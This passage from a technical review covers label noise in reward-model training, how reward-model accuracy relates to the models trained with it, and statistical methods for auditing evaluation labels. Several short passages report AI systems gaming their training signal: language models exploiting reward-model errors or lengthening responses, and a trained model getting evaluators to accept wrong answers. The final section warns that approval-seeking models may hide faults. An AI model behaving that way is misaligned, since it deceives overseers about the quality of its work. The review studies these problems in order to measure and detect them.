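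Wu's main measure of damage is the reward margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged over the test pairs. This margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts such a decline. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A to response B, so that A's score settles 2.20 points above B's. If someone flips 10% of the labels at random, A wins only 82% of the recorded comparisons and its lead shrinks to 1.52. With 30% flipped, the lead is 0.66. A stays ahead until 50% are flipped, when the lead reaches zero.

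For any split of opinion, the formula implies that the margin halves by the time 25% of the labels are flipped. The smaller model's 16.3% fits this, but the larger model's 32.6% needs another explanation. Perhaps its scores had not settled after one pass through the data. A smaller margin does no harm by itself, because doubling every score doubles the margin without changing which response wins.

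Changes in the models' choices are a better sign of damage than the drop in accuracy. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 11.3% of the test pairs. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so it must have got about 6.1% of the pairs wrong that the original version got right, and 5.2% right that the original got wrong. With 30% flipped, the two versions disagreed on 20.4% of pairs. The flips didn't cause all of these changes, because models trained on identical labels from different random starting points also disagree on some pairs.

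The noise also made the reward model depend more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random errors can therefore leave a model with a systematic bias, because it still learns simple cues when the errors obscure subtler ones.

In another test, Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by their margin. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed both models' ability to predict preferences, while flipping those with the largest margins did much less damage. Wu considers this worrying because people probably change their answers most often on close calls. But the Bradley-Terry penalty is far larger when a flipped label contradicts a clear preference than when it contradicts a slight one, so one would expect flipping the largest-margin pairs to do more damage. This puzzling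 result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Selecting responses with a corrupted reward model

To test whether the damage matters in use, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model picked the response it scored highest from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64, a method called best-of-N selection. Wu then scored the chosen responses with the reward model trained on the original labels.

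With the original labels, selection raised this reference score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and at 50% it was about zero. Yet every corrupted model's own scores for the selected responses kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. This would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 random numbers is nearly always higher than the highest of two. A rising reward is therefore no evidence that the selected responses are getting better.

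The reference was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, label errors included. The experiment therefore measured how far models trained on corrupted labels differed from one trained on the original labels, and no person judged the selected responses. Flipping half the labels at random removes all the information in them, so the zero gain at 50% was inevitable. The useful finding is that the gain also shrank at lower rates.

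### Half the labels replaced at random

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test on a larger model. They trained reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on HelpSteer2's seven-level preference labels, after replacing some of the labels with levels drawn at random. Three levels favour one response, three favour the other and one is a tie, so only about three in seven of the replaced labels point the wrong way.

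| Labels replaced | Labels reversed (approx.) | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% |

Afsharrad and colleagues call this decline graceful. Replacing half the labels reverses only about a fifth of them, yet the model still lost a quarter of its lead over guessing. At that level, the safety score barely changed, but in reasoning the model lost more than half of its lead over guessing. The category scores are erratic, since the reasoning score was higher when all the labels were random than when half were replaced.

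An 8.6-point fall is obvious to someone who also has the model trained on clean labels. A developer with only the noisy data would see a score of 75.7% without knowing what it could have been. In the same study, the same Llama model also scored 75.7% on RewardBench after training on the original labels with a different formula, one that gives strong preferences more weight. A developer couldn't tell from the score alone whether the labels or the training formula had lowered it.

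In a second test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one level, and the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they moved every label. This is only partly reassuring, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the gap between the two scores when a reward model ranked a pair wrongly. A model trained in the standard way on the original labels made 433 errors on RewardBench, and in those errors it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong answer. Pairwise accuracy counts such an error the same as one where the scores were nearly tied. Their method, which learns from the strength of each preference, made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5. Some of the difference in gaps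 may arise because the new method scales the scores differently.

### Does random noise average out?

Accuracy may barely fall in these results because random errors cancel out over many pairs, so the model still learns which response people prefer. A more worrying possibility is that the errors do damage the model, but accuracy is too insensitive to show it.

Both are partly right. If fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, the preferred response still gets more of the labels on average, so a reward model with enough data would recover the right order. The models in these experiments had limited data, and their choices changed on many pairs. In Wu's accuracy figures, the pairs they newly got right mostly offset the pairs they newly got wrong, but a developer who uses the reward model is affected by each choice, including the bad ones.

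Averaging also gives no protection against a mistake confined to a rare kind of response, and best-of-N selection can make such responses common. Suppose 0.5% of a language model's responses contain a certain fault, and the reward model wrongly scores these above all others. Only about 1% of random test pairs contain one faulty and one sound response, so the mistake lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. But picking the best of 64 responses raises the fault's frequency from 0.5% to 27%, because there is a 27% chance that at least one of the 64 has the fault, and the reward model will pick a faulty response whenever there is one.

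Reinforcement learning can go further, because it trains the language model to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly. The reward model's errors therefore matter only when the language model produces responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the trained model?

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy mainly because they expect a more accurate one to produce a better language model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it the "proxy gap". The direct way to measure that quality is to train a language model with each reward model and have people compare the results, but this is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did it once to find cheaper tests that predict the outcome,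 and released them as a benchmark called PPE.

What misbehaviour goes unseen depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with how well they picked the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.87, so accuracy was a good guide to how well a model selected responses.

The same researchers also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 gave poor results, but those that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced language models of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results. Their developers had built them from a different base model than the one being trained, or had trained them on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient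 for reinforcement learning.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical reason. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those that score above average more likely. If a reward model gives all the likely responses nearly the same score, the language model has little to learn from, even if the ranking is perfect. Reward variance measures the spread of scores over the responses that the language model tends to write. The researchers prove that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of this variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer.

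The researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a reward model called ArmoRM to define true quality. They made one reward model that ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. Five ordinary reward models ranked the language model's own responses correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, but their scores had three to six times the variance. The language model improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses.

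The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial reward model with squeezed scores, and the comparison included few reward models. Accuracy also matters more over longer training. The less accurate models raised true quality quickly at first, but quality levelled off sooner and could then fall as the language model exploited their errors. For best-of-N selection, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, which fits the high correlation that Malik and colleagues found.

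Some errors can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one excellent response worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8, and many bad ones worth −1. Training raises the chance of a response in proportion to both how likely it already is and how far it scores above average. If the language model writes the mediocre response much more often than the excellent one, training with the correct scores makes it write the mediocre one almost every time, and this can continue for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 prevents this. By the same reasoning, giving a bad response a moderately high score can stall training even if the best response scores higher.

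Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They tested how well the models' improvement was predicted by ordinary accuracy and by adjusted versions that ignore errors unlikely to do harm. The adjusted versions usually predicted improvement better, but no correlation reached 0.4 and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8, so accuracy could still be fairly useful. They measured response quality mainly with ArmoRM, though the results were similar when a GPT model judged the responses.

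*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a developer's report, found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

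Two reward models can have nearly the same accuracy and still produce very different language models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train Qwen3-8B under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both cases. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but the average score of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

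Lai and colleagues attribute this to correct choices made for bad reasons. In their illustration, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response to the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic response uses bullet points. A language model trained with such a judge may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. The last two columns give the share of each judge's correct choices that had faulty reasons:

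| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Faulty reasons, Qwen3-14B | Faulty reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The comparison involves only two judges, and they differ in more than their reasons, so it doesn't prove the cause. The judges' stated reasons also may not have determined their choices. A third language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons agreed with them. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, it wrote the reference reasons after seeing the recorded label. If a label was wrong, Gemini had to justify it anyway, and a judge could get full marks only by giving a similar justification.

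A second experiment controls for more of these differences. Lai and colleagues trained two new judges from Qwen3-14B, rewarding one for correct choices and the other only when both the choice and the reasons were right. On the PPE pairs, both chose correctly 65.7% of the time, but the first gave faulty reasons for 45.7% of its correct choices and the second for 26.9%. Language models trained with judges of the second kind did better across science, coding, instruction following and general tasks. Better reasons may not explain all of this improvement, because the second judge was also about four points more accurate on RewardBench 2.

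## How can a model's real accuracy be recovered?

A developer can estimate a model's real accuracy even when some test labels are wrong. Every method needs either some better labels or an assumption about who makes which mistakes. The most reliable method is to have careful reviewers check a sample of items, but the result depends heavily on how the developer picks the sample.

### Auditing matches as well as mismatches

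Developers who doubt their labels often start with the items where the model's answer differs from the recorded label. Suppose a model scores 92% on a test of 50,000 items, and reviewers find that the model was right in 60% of the 4,000 mismatches. If the developer counts those 2,400 items as correct, the score rises to 96.8%.

This flatters the model, because reviewing mismatches can only raise a score. The marks that the model did not deserve are all among the 46,000 matches, where the model and the label may be wrong together. If reviewers also check some matches and find the model wrong in 2% of them, its corrected accuracy is

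0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.60 = 95.0%

The 2% matters because there are more than eleven times as many matches as mismatches.

With 200 random reviews in each group, the standard error of this estimate is

√(0.92² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.08² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 200)

or about one percentage point. More than nine tenths of the variance comes from the matches, so a developer with 400 reviews to spend should put most of them there:

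| Items reviewed | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 mismatches | 96.8% | 0.2 points |
| 400 items from the whole test | 95.0% | 1.1 points |
| 200 matches and 200 mismatches | 95.0% | 1.0 points |
| 307 matches and 93 mismatches | 95.0% | 0.8 points |

The mismatch-only audit looks the most precise, yet it is the only one that gives the wrong answer on average.

Two hundred reviews of matches are still too few to estimate the rate of a rare fault precisely. Four faults in 200 reviews is a rate of 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. At 5%, the corrected accuracy would be only about 92%. Reviewers should also not know which answer came from the model or whether it matched the label, because either could bias them.

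Statisticians call this design two-phase sampling. The first phase measures every item cheaply, and the second takes a more expensive measurement of a sample chosen with the help of the first. Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, combines cheap and expensive labels similarly. In its basic form, it takes the score on the cheap labels and adds the average correction found in a random sample. In the example, this would have a standard error of 1.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the recorded labels, because a review changes the model's mark on 6.6% of the items, while the model is wrong on only 5%. A later version gives the cheap labels less weight when they are poor predictors, which lowers the standard error to about 1.0. Zhang and Martinez (2025) point out in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* that such methods are valid because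 of how the sample was drawn and need no assumption about how the cheap labels go wrong.

The word-sense audit by Philippov and colleagues had no random sample of this kind, because the lexicographers saw only items that GPT-5.5 had disputed. The researchers instead counted the unreviewed items on which at least four of five other model families rejected the label, and found 51 among 4,554, or 1.1%. They concede that this cannot replace a random check. If the lexicographers had checked a random 200 of the 4,554 items and found no errors, the researchers could have been 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of those labels were wrong, regardless of any mistakes the models shared.

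To compare two models, reviewers only need to check the items on which the models disagree. If the models disagree on 6% of a two-class test, reviewing a random 200 of those items estimates the true accuracy gap with a standard error of at most 0.4 points.

### How many ratings should each item get?

An audit works when careful reviewers can settle on one right answer. If people sincerely disagree, the developer may want to know how they split, and that takes several ratings per item. Dorner and Hardt advise collecting one label per item, but they assume the aim is to rank models by accuracy. For other metrics, studies often find it better to collect more ratings on fewer items.

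Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated people rating comments on a scale and fitted the simulation to real datasets on toxic and offensive language. Model A answered exactly as the simulated people did, and model B's answers were slightly distorted. The researchers then measured how easily a significance test could show that A was better. When they scored each model by the distance between its average rating and the average human rating, the best use of a fixed budget was often to collect as many as 100 ratings per item.

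The reverse was true when they counted the items on which A came closer than B. If A is off by 0.10 on an item and B by 0.12, a few more ratings may change A's error to 0.11, but A is still closer. Extra ratings therefore change this count less than extra items do.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise by resampling real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Model B was a copy of A with 30% of its answers changed at random. The table gives the smallest budget they tried at which the difference between A and B was significant, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget. "Accuracy" compares the most common human answer with the model's most common answer.

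| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: per item | Average distance: total ratings | Average distance: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, safety of chatbot conversations | 5,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| D3code, offensive text rated in 21 countries | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity, social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 |

The best number of ratings for plain accuracy ranged from 1 to 100, so no single rule fits all datasets. The Toxicity figure also depends on who did the rating. Each group of people rated a batch of 20 comments, and one strict person can push up the ratings of all 20. When the researchers ignored this and treated the ratings as independent, 500 seemed to be enough instead of 2,500.

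A budget of 1,000 ratings at 100 per item covers only ten items. That was enough here because B's faults were spread evenly, so any ten items would reveal them. A real model may fail on one kind of request that makes up 0.5% of the test, and ten items would almost certainly miss it. The simulated models also answered each item as many times as the people did, which made extra ratings more useful than they would be for a model that answers once. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found, in contrast, that rating twice as many documents once each gives more stable rankings than rating each document twice. It did not test dozens of ratings per item, so it doesn't directly contradict the other two studies.

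The choice of score explains much of the difference. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every item. Model X gives the majority answer a probability of 70%, and model Y gives it 99%. Both have the same accuracy, but X matches the human split better. With hundreds of ratings per item, the average distance from the observed split is close to 0 for X and 0.29 for Y. With one rating per item, every observed split is 100 to 0, and the average distance is 0.42 for X and 0.30 for Y, which makes the overconfident model look better. The logarithmic penalty used to train reward models still favors X with single ratings, averaging 0.61 for X and 1.39 for Y. A developer who has only one rating per item should therefore choose the score with care.

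In 2021, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced another approach, disagreement deconvolution, which separates people's lasting opinions from their slips. They estimated how often annotators contradict their own earlier answers, used this to infer the answer each person would usually give, and compared the model with each person separately. Suppose 80% of people consider a comment harmless, but everyone clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. About 77% of the ratings will then be "harmless". The formula for independent label errors recovers the real share: (0.77 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.80. A model that answers "harmless" scores 100% against the majority label, 77% against individual ratings and 80% against lasting opinions.

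On one toxicity task, this correction lowered a classifier's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.73. The drop reflects how many people would disagree with the classifier's verdicts, which is unavoidable when each comment gets a single verdict. It does not show that the classifier predicted the majority view badly. The method also treats a mistake that a person makes consistently as an opinion, so it does not remove such mistakes.

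### Estimating annotators' errors from their agreement

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each annotator is wrong without knowing any of the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then updates the guess, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

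A simple case shows why this can work. Three annotators label items in two classes, each is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent and equally common in both classes. Write p₁ for the first annotator's accuracy, and s₁₂ for twice the agreement rate between the first and second, minus one. Then

(2p₁ − 1)² = s₁₂ × s₁₃ / s₂₃

If the three pairs of annotators agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the values of s are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives the first annotator an accuracy of 90%, and the same calculation gives the others 80% and 70%. The model under test can take the place of one annotator, so the method appears to recover the model's corrected accuracy from agreement rates alone.

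The result depends entirely on the model and the two people making their mistakes independently. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, while the two people are each right 80% of the time but make exactly the same mistakes. They agree with each other on every item and with the model on 74%. The formula gives the people an accuracy of 100% and the model 74%, because it cannot distinguish agreement on correct answers from agreement on shared mistakes. If the model and one person shared their mistakes instead, the formula would give those two an accuracy of 100%.

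### When a language model judges the same answer ten times

Repeated judgements of the same item by one language model are especially far from independent. Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, making 52,500 judgements in total. If one model had written all the answers, the share that were correct would be that model's accuracy.

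A correlation ρ between repeated judgements reduces the value of n judgements to

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, ten judgements are worth 1.22. On the benchmark's easier half, where about half the answers were right, the correlations ran from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More repetition hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ. A model that misreads an answer tends to misread it every time.

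The usual statistical model in the Dawid and Skene tradition treats the ten judgements as independent, so when a judge accepts an answer all ten times, it treats that consistency as proof of accuracy. The model underestimated the judges' errors in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and half of the benchmark. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts) never contained the value calculated from human labels.

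Zhang and Martinez use a beta-binomial model, in which every answer has its own probability of acceptance. A judge may accept one wrong answer 95% of the time and another 2% of the time. One extra parameter describes how widely these probabilities vary, and estimating it takes at least five judgements per item. On the easier half of the benchmark, the resulting 95% intervals contained the human-labelled value about 90% of the time. However, the intervals for the false acceptance rate were 53 percentage points wide on average, which is too wide for most decisions.

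The new model is also inaccurate when the correlation is very high. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates added up to 25%, but the model's estimate of that total from ten judgements averaged about 6%.

A small set of human labels helps much more than further judgements. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, and approves 37.5% of a model's answers. If the developer knows both rates, the model's accuracy is

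(0.375 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 30%

The correction divides by the judge's acceptance gap, so a smaller gap magnifies errors in the approval rate. A one-point error changes the estimated share of right answers by 1.3 points when the gap is 0.75 and by 10 points when it is 0.1. Zhang and Martinez tested the effect of revealing the human labels for 10% of the answers. In settings where judges accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, this reduced the average error in the estimate from 12.2 points to 2.7. They had chosen a labelled sample with nearly the same share of right answers as the full set, so an ordinary random sample would help less. The labels did not make it easier to tell which of the other answers were right.

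### Certifying a model without correct labels

Some researchers look only for a bound on accuracy. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) try to prove, without any correct labels, that a model is more accurate than the average annotator.

Their first step limits how good the annotators can be. If two annotators are each right with probability p, and one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, then both are right at least p² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so the agreement rate a is at least p², and

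p ≤ √a

When annotators agree 73% of the time, the average annotator is right at most about 85% of the time. Shared mistakes raise the agreement rate, which makes this limit looser but still valid.

The second step uses the model's measured accuracy against the annotators' combined label as a lower bound on its corrected accuracy. This bound is valid only if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the wrong one. If the model's lower bound exceeds the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

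Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on two artificial tasks with known answers, in which ten crowdworkers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 pictures. Both assumptions held. They then applied the method to published results on real tasks:

| Task | Annotators' accuracy, at most | Best model's accuracy, at least | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
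| Film reviews, five classes | 66.0% | 59.1% | none |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The first confidence is low because that test has only 1,821 items. The second row does not show that people were better than the model, because a lower bound for one and an upper bound for the other may not settle which is more accurate.

This certificate needs several labels per item. If a two-class test records one annotator's choice, the ceiling on measured accuracy is at most (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, as derived earlier, where a is the agreement rate. That never exceeds √a, the score a model must beat, so even a perfect model would fail to earn the certificate. At 73% agreement, for example, the ceiling is at most 84%, but the model would have to score above 85%. Using the majority label from three annotators can raise the ceiling to as much as 93%, so a model could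 then earn the certificate.

The second assumption fails when a model has learned the annotators' mistakes, as SANDWiCH had in the word-sense audit. The method would treat SANDWiCH's 86.1% on the 2022 labels as a lower bound on its accuracy, but SANDWiCH scored 85.2% on the 2026 correction.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some correct labels to test the assumptions. But a developer who has correct labels for a random sample can use them to estimate the model's accuracy directly, without either assumption. The certificate is most useful for old datasets that nobody can afford to review again. Even then, it compares the model only with the average annotator, who may be a hurried crowdworker.

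### Labels from proofs, tests and planted flaws

In some fields, a developer can check answers without having a person judge each one. A proof checker, for example, is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It can reliably show that the proof supports the formal statement, but a person or a model must first translate the original question into that statement. If the translation leaves out a condition, a correct proof may answer the wrong question.

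Audits of SWE-bench found that software tests have the same weakness on a larger scale. The errors in these tests are systematic, so a model trained against the tests can learn the errors.

Another method is to take a sound answer and plant a flaw in it, such as a wrong number. The builder then knows which version is worse, so the label doesn't need a vote. This works if the original was sound and the flaw is the only important difference. RM-Bench didn't meet the second condition because it also changed the style. Planted flaws cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

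### Relabelling by AI models

Language models can now relabel a whole dataset for much less than people would charge, but a model that shares the relabeller's mistakes will get credit for them. Suppose an AI relabeller is right on 97% of items. Model P is right on 95%, and makes all of the relabeller's mistakes plus some of its own. Model Q is right on 96%, and its mistakes are independent of the relabeller's. Against the new labels, P scores 98% and Q about 93%, so the worse model leads by about five points. The same problem arises when a model shares human annotators' mistakes, but with an AI relabeller the models most likely to benefit are those closely related to it.

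Philippov and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI relabelling can nevertheless improve data. They had frontier models relabel all 226,036 items in SemCor, the main training set for word-sense systems, then retrained three older systems, including BEM and ConSeC, changing only the labels. All three improved by several points on test sets that were not part of the relabelling. The gains closed about half of the roughly ten-point gap between the older systems and the frontier models on the corrected test.

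The gains on the older human-labelled tests are more convincing because GPT-5.5 was not used to make those labels. The researchers also trained a new small system on relabelled data, which scored 90.5% on their own corrected test. They treat that score only as confirmation, since GPT-5.5 had produced the training labels and helped to choose which test labels to review.

The corrected test does not seem to favour GPT-5.5 alone, since Claude Fable 5 gained almost as much from the corrections. Claude Fable 5 also scored highest on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, though the differences among the top three models could be due to chance. As Philippov and colleagues acknowledge, the frontier models may still share mistakes, and comparing the models cannot reveal them.

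Zhang and Martinez's tests of seven judges show how relabelling can fail. When the judges had to solve each problem without seeing the reference answer, all seven accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones on the harder half of the benchmark. When they saw the reference answer, all seven accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. That half contained only about 24 right answers, and the judges were small by 2026 standards, so frontier models would probably do better. But the comparison suggests that a relabeller is most useful when it has information that the evaluated model lacked, such as a trusted solution or the result of running a program. Asking the same model to reconsider the same question adds much less.

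A developer can limit circularity by choosing a relabeller from another model family, but the best safeguard is again a random human audit. The audit should include items on which the relabeller, the recorded label and the evaluated model all agree, because an error shared by all three would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Faults that reviewers cannot recognise

Each of these methods measures how well a model agrees with a better set of labels. Those labels match the intended behaviour only if the reviewers can recognise that behaviour and are answering the question the developer cares about.

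The word-sense labels illustrate the second condition. WordNet, the dictionary used for the test, lists "despite that" and "by contrast" as separate senses of "however". Even the three lexicographers agreed only moderately on the reviewed items (kappa 0.54). When Philippov and colleagues merged senses that they considered the same concept, GPT-5.5's score rose from 95.6% to 98.7%, though its answers did not change. The higher figure may be the better measure of the model's accuracy for a learner's dictionary, but a linguist who needs the fine distinctions would use the lower one.

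A developer can partly test whether reviewers recognise faults by planting known ones among the items in an audit. In the example at the start of this section, reviewers found the model wrong on about 5% of all items. If they catch only 70% of the planted faults and raise no false alarms, the real error rate is closer to 7.2%, and the corrected accuracy falls from 95.0% to 92.8%. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 65% of a trained model's wrong answers to questions about long texts. Reviewers who missed that many faults would measure 95.0% accuracy for a model whose true accuracy was about 86%.

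The adjustment assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as the model's own. A model trained to win approval may produce faults that are much harder to find, and nobody can plant a kind of fault they don't yet know how to recognise.
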